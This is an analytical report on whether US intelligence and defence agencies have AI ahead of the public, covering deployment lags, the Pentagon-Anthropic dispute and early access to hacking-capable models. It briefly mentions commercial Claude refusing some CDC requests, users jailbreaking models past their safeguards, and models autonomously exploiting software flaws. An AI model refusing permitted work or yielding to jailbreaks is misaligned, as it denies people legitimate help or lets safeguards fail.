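Several people who have worked in secret programmes have spoken publicly about AI, and some of their statements suggest that the agencies are ahead. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's internal documents. Outsiders can check directly whether the NSA was ahead at the time by comparing these documents with the public systems of the same years.

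### How to weigh a statement

The reliability of a claim depends most on the speaker's access to secret programmes, because even a senior official may not know about one in the same building. The NSA's head of research would probably know about a large AI project at the agency, but an investor who attended one White House meeting would not.

Officials may exaggerate what a system can do to win a bigger budget or frighten an enemy, and contractors may do so to win customers. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank, told the Associated Press that the armed forces and intelligence agencies had promoted "miracle weapons" since the Vietnam War and that these had fallen short. Officials may also play down an ability to keep it secret, but they rarely need to lie about it because they can decline to comment.

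The agencies requested $9 billion in 2026 to run companies' models. That request is better evidence that they depend on industry than any speech is, because it backs the claim with money.

### Officials who describe catching up

Gilbert Herrera became head of the NSA's Research Directorate in 2021, after almost 40 years at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Five months after ChatGPT's release, he told The Record in *The NSA’s research chief on emerging tech* (2023) that AI was developing "much faster than I ever expected", and he called its progress at writing "beyond belief". He had never thought AI could help with research and was only beginning to change his mind.

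If the NSA had built its own ChatGPT years earlier, its research chief, Herrera, would almost certainly have known what such a model could do. Admitting his surprise was also slightly embarrassing, because he had just said that his directorate's job included preventing technological surprise. He could have been pretending, but avoiding the subject would have been easier. His surprise is therefore good evidence against a large NSA lead in 2023, though another agency could have had a programme he didn't know about.

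Other NSA leaders were still making plans for AI in 2023. In July the deputy director, George Barnes, said the agency had to "figure out how to harness" AI, according to Munoz (2023). Defense One (2023) reported that by September the agency had finished a roadmap that considered how to use generative AI, which produces text or images. The director, General Paul Nakasone, said the NSA already used AI, mainly for signals intelligence.

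Nakasone also warned that America's lead in AI "should not be taken for granted", according to Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). He meant a lead over rival countries, which American companies could provide. The description of an NSA podcast, *The Cutting Edge of Classified* (2024), likewise refers to how the agency stays ahead of "its foreign adversaries". Readers can easily mistake such remarks for claims that the government is ahead of the public.

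The CIA's head of AI innovation, Lakshmi Raman, said the agency was "captured by the generative AI zeitgeist just like the entire world", according to Defense One's *The US intelligence community is embracing generative AI* (2024). In Bajak's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024), the CIA's technology chief, Nand Mulchandani, said the agency was trying all the major models because they kept overtaking one another. Thousands of analysts used the CIA's chatbot, Osiris, which ran on several companies' models. But Osiris handled only unclassified information, so the CIA would not have put a secret model in it.

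The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, had data that few companies could match but lacked a suitable model. In December 2023 it asked outside developers for a new type of generative AI that could extract geographic information from its images. Its director of innovation complained that existing models "don't understand the basics of geography".

In November 2024 the intelligence agencies received their first common guidance on foundation models (large general-purpose models). *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) notes that the guidance's title refers to their "acquisition and use", a small clue that officials expected to get these models from someone else. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to a wide range of models (Defense One, 2026). The following month another official, whose directorate works on intelligence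 collection and cyberdefence, said analysts would probably soon use AI to assess scattered pieces of information, which could take days or weeks with existing methods.

### A contractor's claim to have been three years early

Bajak also reported the best-known claim on the other side. In 2019 a Silicon Valley company, Rhombus Power, worked on Sable Spear, a Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) project to map the illegal fentanyl trade. Bajak wrote that the company used generative AI to summarise evidence for possible criminal cases, three years before ChatGPT.

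Two earlier accounts explain how Sable Spear worked: Defense One's *Military Scientists Harness AI To Fight Synthetic Opioids* (2019) and an article by Craig Dudley, a DIA division chief, in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2021).

1. The software took in data from 43 million websites, eight million cargo receipts, a billion satellite images and about 20 other sources.
2. It extracted details such as phone numbers and addresses, then linked those that seemed to belong to the same people or companies.
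3. It looked for suspicious patterns. For example, a firm's address might be an empty field in a satellite image, or several websites might share the same unusual code.
4. It gave each suspect a score on a "criminality index". Someone who had posted 30 advertisements for fentanyl scored higher than someone who had posted four.
5. It could gather the evidence against a suspect into a "charge sheet".

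After four months, the company had identified twice as many companies, five times as many people and ten times as many illegal activities as the DIA's analysts. Some were false alarms, which the analysts used to correct the software.

Neither account mentions software that could hold a conversation or write freely on any subject. The DIA called Sable Spear a "mass data analytics tool", according to *Defense Intelligence Agency uses artificial intelligence to confront opioid crisis* (Van Dam, 2019). The summaries may have been the charge sheets, which a program could produce by filling in a template. Even if Rhombus used a language model, that wouldn't mean it was three years ahead of the public, because in 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of plausible text.

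Rhombus also told the Associated Press that its generative AI had predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine four months in advance, with 80% certainty. One correct forecast is weak evidence of skill. Rhombus gave the invasion only 1.6 times the probability that a forecaster guessing 50% would have given it. Judging the system would require a list of all its forecasts, including the wrong ones.

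Dudley argued that discovery should begin with public data, because the data and the algorithms changed too quickly for anyone to reproduce them in a classified environment. He argued this even though he wanted the government to spend billions more on AI and so had good reason to praise secret work.

### Andreessen's account of a White House meeting

The investor Marc Andreessen is the source of a popular story about secret science. In The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, an interview recorded soon after the 2024 election, he said Biden administration officials had told him in meetings that the government classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI.

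His business partner, Ben Horowitz, gave a narrower account in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026). Horowitz had argued that restricting AI models would amount to outlawing mathematics. The official replied that the government could do it because it had done so "in the '40s around nuclear physics", and that some of the material was still secret.

The official's point about nuclear physics is true and well known. A 1946 law made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. Horowitz wondered whether secrecy had also held back fundamental physics, but said, "I really don't know what they did."

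Both men described a threat to classify companies' work in the future, which would make most sense if the companies were doing the important research. Neither claimed that the government had better AI. Their accounts support each other only a little, because both men invest in AI start-ups and had an interest in opposing regulation. Andreessen also gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Donald Trump's campaign.

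### What the Snowden documents showed

NSA and GCHQ staff wrote the leaked documents for colleagues and budget officials, so they had little reason to hide what their systems could do. They might still have exaggerated to win money or praise. Journalists published only some of the documents, and Snowden may not have had access to the most secret programmes.

The intelligence agencies requested $52.6 billion for 2013, including $10.8 billion for the NSA. The NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a project that included getting companies to weaken their own encryption products. It would not have needed this project if it could break all encryption by mathematics alone.

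A smaller research programme, Penetrating Hard Targets, cost $79.7 million, according to DW's *NSA building super computer* (2014). One of its aims was to find out whether anyone could build a quantum computer powerful enough to break codes. The NSA hoped to fully control two semiconductor qubits, the units a quantum computer calculates with, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, in 2013, according to The Washington Post's *Excerpts from the “black budget,” Volume 2, “Combined Cryptologic Program”* (2014). Physicists in Austria had linked 14 qubits of another type in 2011. Techdirt's *NSA Trying To Build A Quantum Computer To Crack Lots Of Encryption* (2014) noted the Post's conclusion that the NSA was no closer to success than other scientists.

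#### Turning speech into text

Speech recognition offers the best comparison because spies and companies both wanted it. The usual measure is

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

The rate can exceed 100% if a program adds many words that nobody said.

British intelligence tested three commercial speech-to-text systems on secret recordings, mostly of people with Northern Irish accents, according to *SIRDCC Speech Technology WG assessment of current STT technology* (2009). After training and tuning, the best system, Byblos, had a word error rate of 60%. IBM's had 76%, and one from an Austrian company had 101%. Before that training, Byblos transcribed a few ordinary phone remarks as a string that began "critical credit book books post post purple".

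Byblos came from an American company, BBN, and the NSA had used it for at least ten years. The NSA had also tried software from Dragon, which sold dictation programs to the public. In public research, a University of Cambridge system reached a 16% word error rate on news broadcasts in 1997. The figures show that the agencies had no secret system that could transcribe difficult calls accurately, but not that their software was worse than Cambridge's, because news is much easier to transcribe than a phone call.

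The agencies' advantage came from their recordings. In NSA experiments, systems trained on public speech had error rates about 20 percentage points higher on the agency's own recordings of American English than on public speech. Training on similar secret recordings narrowed that gap by about 13 points. Each hour of transcribed speech for training cost around £1,500, so even the agencies had limited amounts.

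Intelligence agencies still found uses for poor transcripts. GCHQ adjusted Byblos to listen for strings of digits, and it reliably detected phone numbers spoken by Caribbean drug smugglers. In 2004 the NSA introduced RHINEHART, which let analysts search huge numbers of calls for words such as "detonator", according to an investigation by The Intercept that ZNetwork republished. In 2006 the NSA brought a newer system to Baghdad, VoiceRT, which was designed to index a million recordings a day. No public service searched phone calls on that scale, so the NSA was ahead in using the technology, though it relied on software from companies.

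Thomas Drake, who worked at the NSA until 2008, had seen its speech recognition systems. He told The Intercept (2015) that official silence about the technology was a "black hole" that concealed something "really significant". The documents support him on how widely the NSA used speech recognition, but they don't support the idea of a secret breakthrough in accuracy. Also in 2015, a DARPA office director said "we are not very good at that" about transcribing phone conversations.

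Robert Litt, the intelligence agencies' chief lawyer, would not acknowledge that the speech-to-text techniques existed. But an NSA guide leaked by Snowden lists the existence of the agency's speech-to-text models as unclassified, so his refusal is not evidence of an extraordinary ability.

#### Finding couriers in phone records

Another NSA project, SKYNET, looked for al-Qaeda couriers among mobile phone users in Pakistan. It used a random forest, a method that academics had published by 2001. This method combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts people through a series of questions about their data.

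According to The Intercept's *SKYNET*, a set of leaked slides, the NSA had only seven known couriers' phones to train its program on. To test the method, analysts left out one phone at a time and checked whether the program could find it. When set to miss half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of other people. Across the 55 million users in the NSA's records, that rate would produce about 99,000 false alarms, according to Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* If 1,000 of those users were couriers, the program would find 500, and only about one in 200 of the people it flagged would be a courier. The slides date from about 2012, and the NSA may have since improved or dropped the method.

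GCHQ was also looking for better methods. Its *HIMR Data Mining Research Problem Book* (2011) set out at least three years of work for mathematicians at a British research institute. One of its four topics was how to go beyond supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled. Researchers at the NSA, GCHQ's closest partner, received copies, so the NSA had probably not already solved these problems.

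| Task | Intelligence agencies | Public work | Who was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising speech | Company software trained on secret recordings, 2009 | Similar software from companies and universities | Agencies on their own recordings |
| Searching phone calls in bulk | In use from 2004 | No similar service | Agencies |
| Finding suspects in phone records | Random forest, about 2012 | Random forests published by 2001 | Neither, in method |
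| Building a quantum computer | Control of two qubits planned for 2013 | 14 qubits linked in 2011 | Public researchers |

In 2009 the British speech experts in the SIRDCC Speech Technology Working Group expected progress to level off as accuracy on clear or public speech approached 90%. By May 2017 Google had announced an error rate below 5%, according to a University of Sheffield timeline. Much of the improvement came from deep learning, a product of open research.

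## Which models run on classified networks, and how late

Spy agencies had long relied on companies' software to transcribe speech, and they turned to companies again for large language models. They then had to get the models onto classified networks, which, for the few models with known dates, happened months after the public could use them.

The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by the most sensitive information they may hold. Impact Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified work, and Impact Level 6 covers secret data. Impact Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). GenAI.mil, the chatbot platform the Pentagon opened to its staff in December 2025, is at Level 5, so its models are not running on a classified network.

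### The known dates

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Microsoft switched on a version for US intelligence agencies in May 2024, in a top-secret cloud with no internet connection (Manson 2024, *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*). Microsoft had started the work in 2022 but finished almost 14 months after GPT-4's public release. The agencies then had to test and accredit the service. Less than two weeks after it went live, OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-4o, to the public. The government approved GPT-4o for top-secret work in January 2025.

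Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models reached a secret network in November 2024. They ran on Amazon's cloud, inside software from the data-analysis company Palantir. Until 2026, Claude was one of very few language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks, according to *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026).

The Pentagon has also used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude Gov has no exact public equivalent. The newest public Claude was then only weeks old, so the lag between public release and classified use could have been very short, or much longer if Anthropic built Claude Gov from an older model.

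| Model | Public release | On a secret or top-secret network | Deployment lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | May 2024, before accreditation | About 14 months, plus accreditation |
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | November 2024 | 8 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | January 2025 | 8 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | November 2024 | 5 months |
| Claude Gov | No exact equivalent | March 2025 | Unknown |
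| Newest ChatGPT models of May 2026 | By May 2026 | Not available in May 2026 | Unknown |
| Grok | Already public | Agreement in February 2026, no date for use | Unknown |
| A version of Gemini | Mid-2026 | Four days later, but on an unnamed network | Unknown |

These dates mark when a model first became available to any staff, not when most staff could use it. Microsoft expected that about 10,000 people would, in theory, have access to its 2024 service. The table also leaves out any secret deployments, some of which may have been faster.

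### Whether the lag is shrinking

The lag fell from 14 months for GPT-4 to five months for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In August 2026 an unnamed Pentagon official said the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. This may have been on GenAI.mil, which had offered Gemini since the platform launched and where updating a model would have been much easier than on a classified network. Four days would be a great improvement for a classified network. The official was also answering complaints that the Pentagon was too slow, and so had a reason to pick its best case.

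ChatGPT took far longer to reach the same unclassified platform. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan on February 9. In June the company expected to launch in early July, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). Staff got it on August 31, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that xAI's Grok arrived the same day.

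The wait for ChatGPT lasted almost seven months, although anyone with a web browser could already use it. During that time, agencies lacked the chips to run its newest versions on classified networks. The shortest lags have probably shrunk since 2023, but there is no good evidence that new models now usually reach classified networks within weeks.

### Why it takes so long

The public gets a new model when the company updates its own servers, but the company and the government have to go through several more steps to put it on a classified network.

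1. **They agree a contract.** The company also needs clearance to handle secrets. The Pentagon's security agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before it granted a top-secret clearance.
2. **They find an isolated data centre.** The company has to put a copy of the model in a facility separate from its ordinary servers. Microsoft overhauled a supercomputer in Iowa for GPT-4. Oracle runs ten cloud regions just for the US government and its customers, according to ExecutiveGov, and these include facilities for top-secret work.
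3. **They check that the chips can run the model.** A data centre built for an older model may lack the chips, power or cooling for a new one, as the agencies found with ChatGPT.
4. **They get the system accredited.** Officials decide whether it is secure enough for a particular kind of information. If it is, they issue an authorisation to operate.
5. **They test the model itself.** The cloud company and the Pentagon give each new Claude model prompts that imitate real work, then compare its answers with those of people and with expected results.

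A company doesn't have to repeat all the slow early steps for every model. Once it has a contract, a clearance and a suitable data centre, its next model may need only testing and a new approval. This probably explains part of why the lag shrank after GPT-4. It also means a new supplier tends to be slow at first, however good its models are.

Updating a model is harder than updating ordinary software. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic can't patch a Claude model that is already in use and has to train a new model to replace it. The copy on the government's network stays as it was when it was delivered, while the public versions improve.

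### The Pentagon's 30-day target

In the AI strategy he signed on January 9, 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release. He also made this a main criterion for choosing which models to buy.

Under the "AI Model Parity" section of the strategy, Pentagon staff would get each new model up to a month after the public, even if the Pentagon always met its target. Parity would be an odd goal for an organisation that already had something better.

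The growth rates that Berg and Ho used for AI companies give a rough idea of what a lag costs. If training compute grows fourfold a year and methods become three times as efficient, the effective compute behind the best public models grows 12-fold a year. For a lag of L months,

public effective compute ÷ classified effective compute = 12^(L/12)

With a 14-month lag, the best model on the classified network would have one-eighteenth, or about 6%, of the effective compute of the best public model. With a five-month lag it would have 36%, and with a 30-day lag about 81%. Growth rates are uncertain, and effective compute rises in steps as new models are released, but cutting the lag from 14 months to one would clearly remove most of the disadvantage.

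The strategy doesn't set a separate target for classified networks. Hegseth wanted GenAI.mil to serve staff "at all classification levels", but according to German, it still handled only unclassified work in April 2026. The Pentagon could therefore claim to have met the 30-day target for a model even if analysts couldn't use it on secret documents.

Meeting the target would also leave less time for security checks. Hegseth listed authorisations to operate among the "blockers" to remove, and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of a model behaving in ways its users did not intend. Faster approval is useful if the old procedure was mostly paperwork, but it could let through a serious flaw that the old procedure would have found.

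### The May agreements and the June memorandum

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its secret and more highly classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Some of these companies develop models, while others mainly supply chips and data centres.

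A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies with agreements were still finalising the details, and the department gave no dates for when their models would be available. Deals for classified use of Grok and ChatGPT were already in place from February. In a letter to Hegseth that July, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the Pentagon had not disclosed the terms of the contracts and asked how they differed from the February ones (Warren 2026).

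Warren also questioned the choice of Reflection, because the start-up had not yet released a model to the public. If the Pentagon got Reflection's model first, it would have a model the public could not use, but this would be a capability lead only if the model were also better than those already on sale.

On June 5, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to change how they buy AI. The changes are meant to bring in the most advanced models quickly from several suppliers, "closing the capability gap" between national security staff and the public. He also asked for a plan within 90 days for giving the agencies enough computing power, including new high-security facilities.

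The memorandum's claims about a shortage are some of the best official evidence on whether agencies are behind the public in AI. Trump signed it as an instruction to people who knew what their agencies had, and false claims would have sent them to fix the wrong problem. The memorandum also makes commercial and open-source AI the normal choice, but agencies may develop their own where security or the nature of a mission rules out a commercial product.

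That exception leaves room for specialised systems, and there is a classified annex too. A small office could also have a better model than the rest of the workforce. But the memorandum would be strange if the government had a frontier model years ahead of the public's, because officials could close the gap by sharing that model more widely.

Most staff who use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, use it for unclassified work. The platform had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Those users had chatbots much like the public's, with extra security.

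### Training on classified data

A company could also make a military version of its model by training it further on classified documents. The model might then understand code names and military jargon, recognise what a normal intercepted message looks like, and connect facts from reports that no single analyst had read.

The danger is that training spreads the contents of thousands of documents across the same set of numbers, and nobody can reliably lock part of that set for some users. Intelligence agencies divide secrets into compartments, and even an analyst with a top-secret clearance can see only the ones needed for the job. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German that "compartmentalization goes out the window" with this kind of training, and that an Iraq specialist might ask such a model for the real names of agents in Asia.

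Raymond's company sells tools for retrieval, the main alternative, so he has an interest in the argument, but the problem is real. Retrieval avoids it because the software can check a user's permissions before opening a secret document. Microsoft chose a similar approach in 2024. Its GPT-4 could read files but not learn from them, so that secrets from one person's questions could not appear in another person's answers.

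An agency could train a separate version for each compartment, but each version would learn from fewer documents. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, told German, "You don't feed it enough and then it can't do its job." Staff would also have more models to test and replace.

The plan does not seem to have gone far. German mentioned a report in spring 2026 that the Pentagon was discussing it, which drew immediate criticism. Under the June memorandum, agencies can use customised commercial models and must set up exchanges for sharing data and models, but it doesn't mention training models on classified data. No agency has announced a finished model of this kind.

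Claude Gov shows that a military version can be useful without any secret training data. Its terms of use allow work that the ordinary version's terms do not, such as offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In 2025 the ordinary commercial Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency.

A model trained on secret documents would be ahead of public models at the tasks it learned from those documents, but not in general, and the time spent on extra training and testing could put it further behind overall. Suppose a company releases a model in March, then spends six months training and testing a secret version. In September, the secret version might interpret radio messages better than any public system, while the public had a newer model that was better at programming. The company would then have to repeat the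 secret training on the newer model or leave analysts to choose between the two.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 tested how much the armed forces depend on the companies that supply their models. Claude was already on classified networks, and the Pentagon used it in Maven, its system for analysing intelligence and suggesting targets. Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons operate without human control.

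In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons, for which it believed Claude was not reliable enough, and on AI surveillance, which it believed the law had not caught up with. In his January strategy, Hegseth then ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract within 180 days.

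Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

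Amodei refused. On February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation that afternoon. On the morning of March 4, his under secretary, Emil Michael, sent Amodei another draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Hegseth formally notified the company of the designation the same day.

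Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had used two different laws. The cases have gone in opposite directions.

| Date in 2026 | California district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| March | Judge temporarily blocks the designation | Anthropic asks for an emergency stay |
| April 8 | – | Court refuses the stay |
| August 27 | Judge rules for Anthropic | – |
| September 25 | – | Court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
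| October 13 | – | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

The California judge found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She also rejected the idea that Anthropic might sabotage Claude during a war, because the company can't see, change or switch off a model on the Pentagon's systems. In Washington, the majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design future limits into Claude, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). That ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to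 take the case because that court has overturned similar rulings three times since 2018.

Hegseth's threats are evidence that the Pentagon had no better model of its own, since he would otherwise have had little reason to consider forcing Anthropic to provide Claude. At the February meeting he told Amodei that the department had "many other vendors to choose from", but he did not claim that it could do without vendors. An official might not mention a secret model even in a private meeting, but if Hegseth had one, he could have dropped Claude quietly instead of starting a public fight.

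By August, officials said that close to 100% of the military systems that had used the government version of Claude had switched to other companies' frontier models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. This suggests that the armed forces depend on the AI industry more than on any one company. When Michael announced the May agreements, he said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

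Anthropic's products were harder to remove outside the Pentagon's own networks. In mid-July the Air Force told its contractors to remove them from weapons and control software by September 1, but within a month it told them to wait. The NSA kept using Mythos throughout.

A supplier that quits, or that the government drops, can stop sending new models to a classified network but can't take back the one already running there. At the growth rates above, a network that kept its last Claude for a year would have a model with a twelfth of the effective compute of the newest public one.

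## Government access to models before the public

Most government staff get a new model after the public does, but a few officials get it earlier, either by testing models before release or by using models that companies give only to chosen organisations. Their lead over the public depends on how long companies wait before releasing a model publicly and how early they give officials access.

### Why companies hold models back

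America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* explains that before a newly trained model is ready to sell, AI companies' staff spend weeks making it cheaper to run, improving it at important tasks and training it to refuse harmful requests. Meanwhile they use it themselves, mostly for programming and AI research. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much code per person as they had on average before 2025, and AI wrote more than 80% of it.

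A company may also gain by delaying a model's release. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, argue that a company has little reason to sell its competitors a tool that speeds up its own research. They expect this motive to grow as models get better at research. But an unreleased model earns nothing from customers, and a rival may release an equally good one first.

### How far ahead undisclosed models are

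The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, estimates that undisclosed models were "about two months ahead of the public frontier" in early 2026. It doesn't explain how it reached this figure. Its only example is o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 and released four months later. That example measures a different delay, because o3 was no longer undisclosed after the announcement.

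Delaney and Acharya gave a vaguer estimate in August 2025, writing that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep each model in-house for "months" before release. Their main example was an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition and that they expected to stay unreleased for months.

The two estimates are compatible because a company can keep a model unreleased longer than the model stays ahead of public ones. If one company withholds a model for four months and a rival releases an equally good one after two, the public is only two months behind.

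The effective compute behind the best public models grows about 12-fold a year at the rates used earlier. A model two months ahead would therefore have about 1.5 times (12^(2/12)) the effective compute of the best public one, and a model four months ahead would have 2.3 times as much.

An agency that gets such a model halfway through a two-month wait is only one month ahead of the public.

### The restricted release of Mythos

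Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

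Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could use it to fix important software. It named 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. News reports put the total at around 40, while Anthropic later put it at roughly 50. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

The NSA was one of the unnamed users of Anthropic's Mythos, according to a source in Axios' *Scoop*. A second source said the agency was using the model although the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests frontier models.

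In August the New York Times reported that the NSA was still using Mythos experimentally, as DiMolfetta notes. The agency was testing the defences of US military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

The NSA had access to a better model than the public did, but a bank and several software companies had it too. Anthropic's staff had used it before any of them.

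### How long the lead lasted

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon caught up with Mythos at hacking. The AI Security Institute found the two models comparable, and the software developer Simon Willison pointed out on April 30 that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available (Willison, 2026).

The institute gave the models 95 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. On the hardest group, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, succeeded 52.4% of the time, 16.2 percentage points less than Mythos Preview.

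GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company's network in two of ten attempts. Only Mythos had done this before. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the network had no active defences, so the result doesn't show how either model would do against a well-defended target. GPT-5.5 might also refuse to help an ordinary customer with an attack.

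Anthropic released its own public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The length of the lead depends on which public model counts as comparable and on when the NSA got access, a date nobody has disclosed. The table uses two possible access dates, the day of the announcement and four weeks earlier (one reading of "several weeks").

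| Start of access | Lead until GPT-5.5 was comparable and public, by April 30 | Lead until Fable 5, June 9 |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | 3.3 weeks | 9 weeks |
| March 10 | 7.3 weeks | 13 weeks |

For hacking, the best estimate of the lead is three to seven weeks, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos in the institute's tests. The lead would be shorter if the NSA joined after the announcement. The longest figure in the table is three months.

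Mythos may have been an unusually large step. In February, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend. Two companies made the jump within weeks of each other, which shows how hard it is for anyone, including a government, to stay ahead for long.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would get access. The company expected many other AI developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

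### The June export restrictions

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export control powers to stop Anthropic from providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to any foreign citizen. The order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone.

Lutnick had reportedly learned that users could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass the safeguards that make them refuse dangerous requests. Officials also feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might use them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed a jailbreak report, apparently from Amazon, rather than a formal test. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to reverse the decision, according to Bloomberg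 Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They complained that it had taken the best models away from those defending computer networks.

Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reported that some NSA analysts lost access to the model, although the agency may have kept earlier versions under previous arrangements. According to a journalist's post about what an official had said, the teams that had used Mythos in red-team tests of the agency's own networks also lost access, because their permission came through Project Glasswing.

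On June 26, the Commerce Department let chosen partners, including their foreign employees, use the models again. It lifted the limits on Fable 5 on June 30, after the public had been without it for 18 days.

An agency doesn't control early access of this kind. A letter from another department interrupted the NSA's use of Mythos 5, which wouldn't have happened with a secret model running on the agency's own computers.

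The restrictions named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so they also left Anthropic's staff free to use any newer model. The America First Policy Institute cites reports that a successor finished training in late June. If those reports are right, some Anthropic employees had a better model than the NSA did.

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an order to make early access more regular. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

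1. The NSA and other agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
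4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Companies can decline to take part. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does, so

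government lead over the public = time before partners get access + time before the public does

If Mythos had gone through this process, officials could have had it 93 days before the public got Fable 5, counting the 30 days before April 7 and the 63 days after. The lead would have been much shorter for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company released to selected organisations on September 3 and promised to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). With the full 30 days of early access, officials would have been little more than a month ahead.

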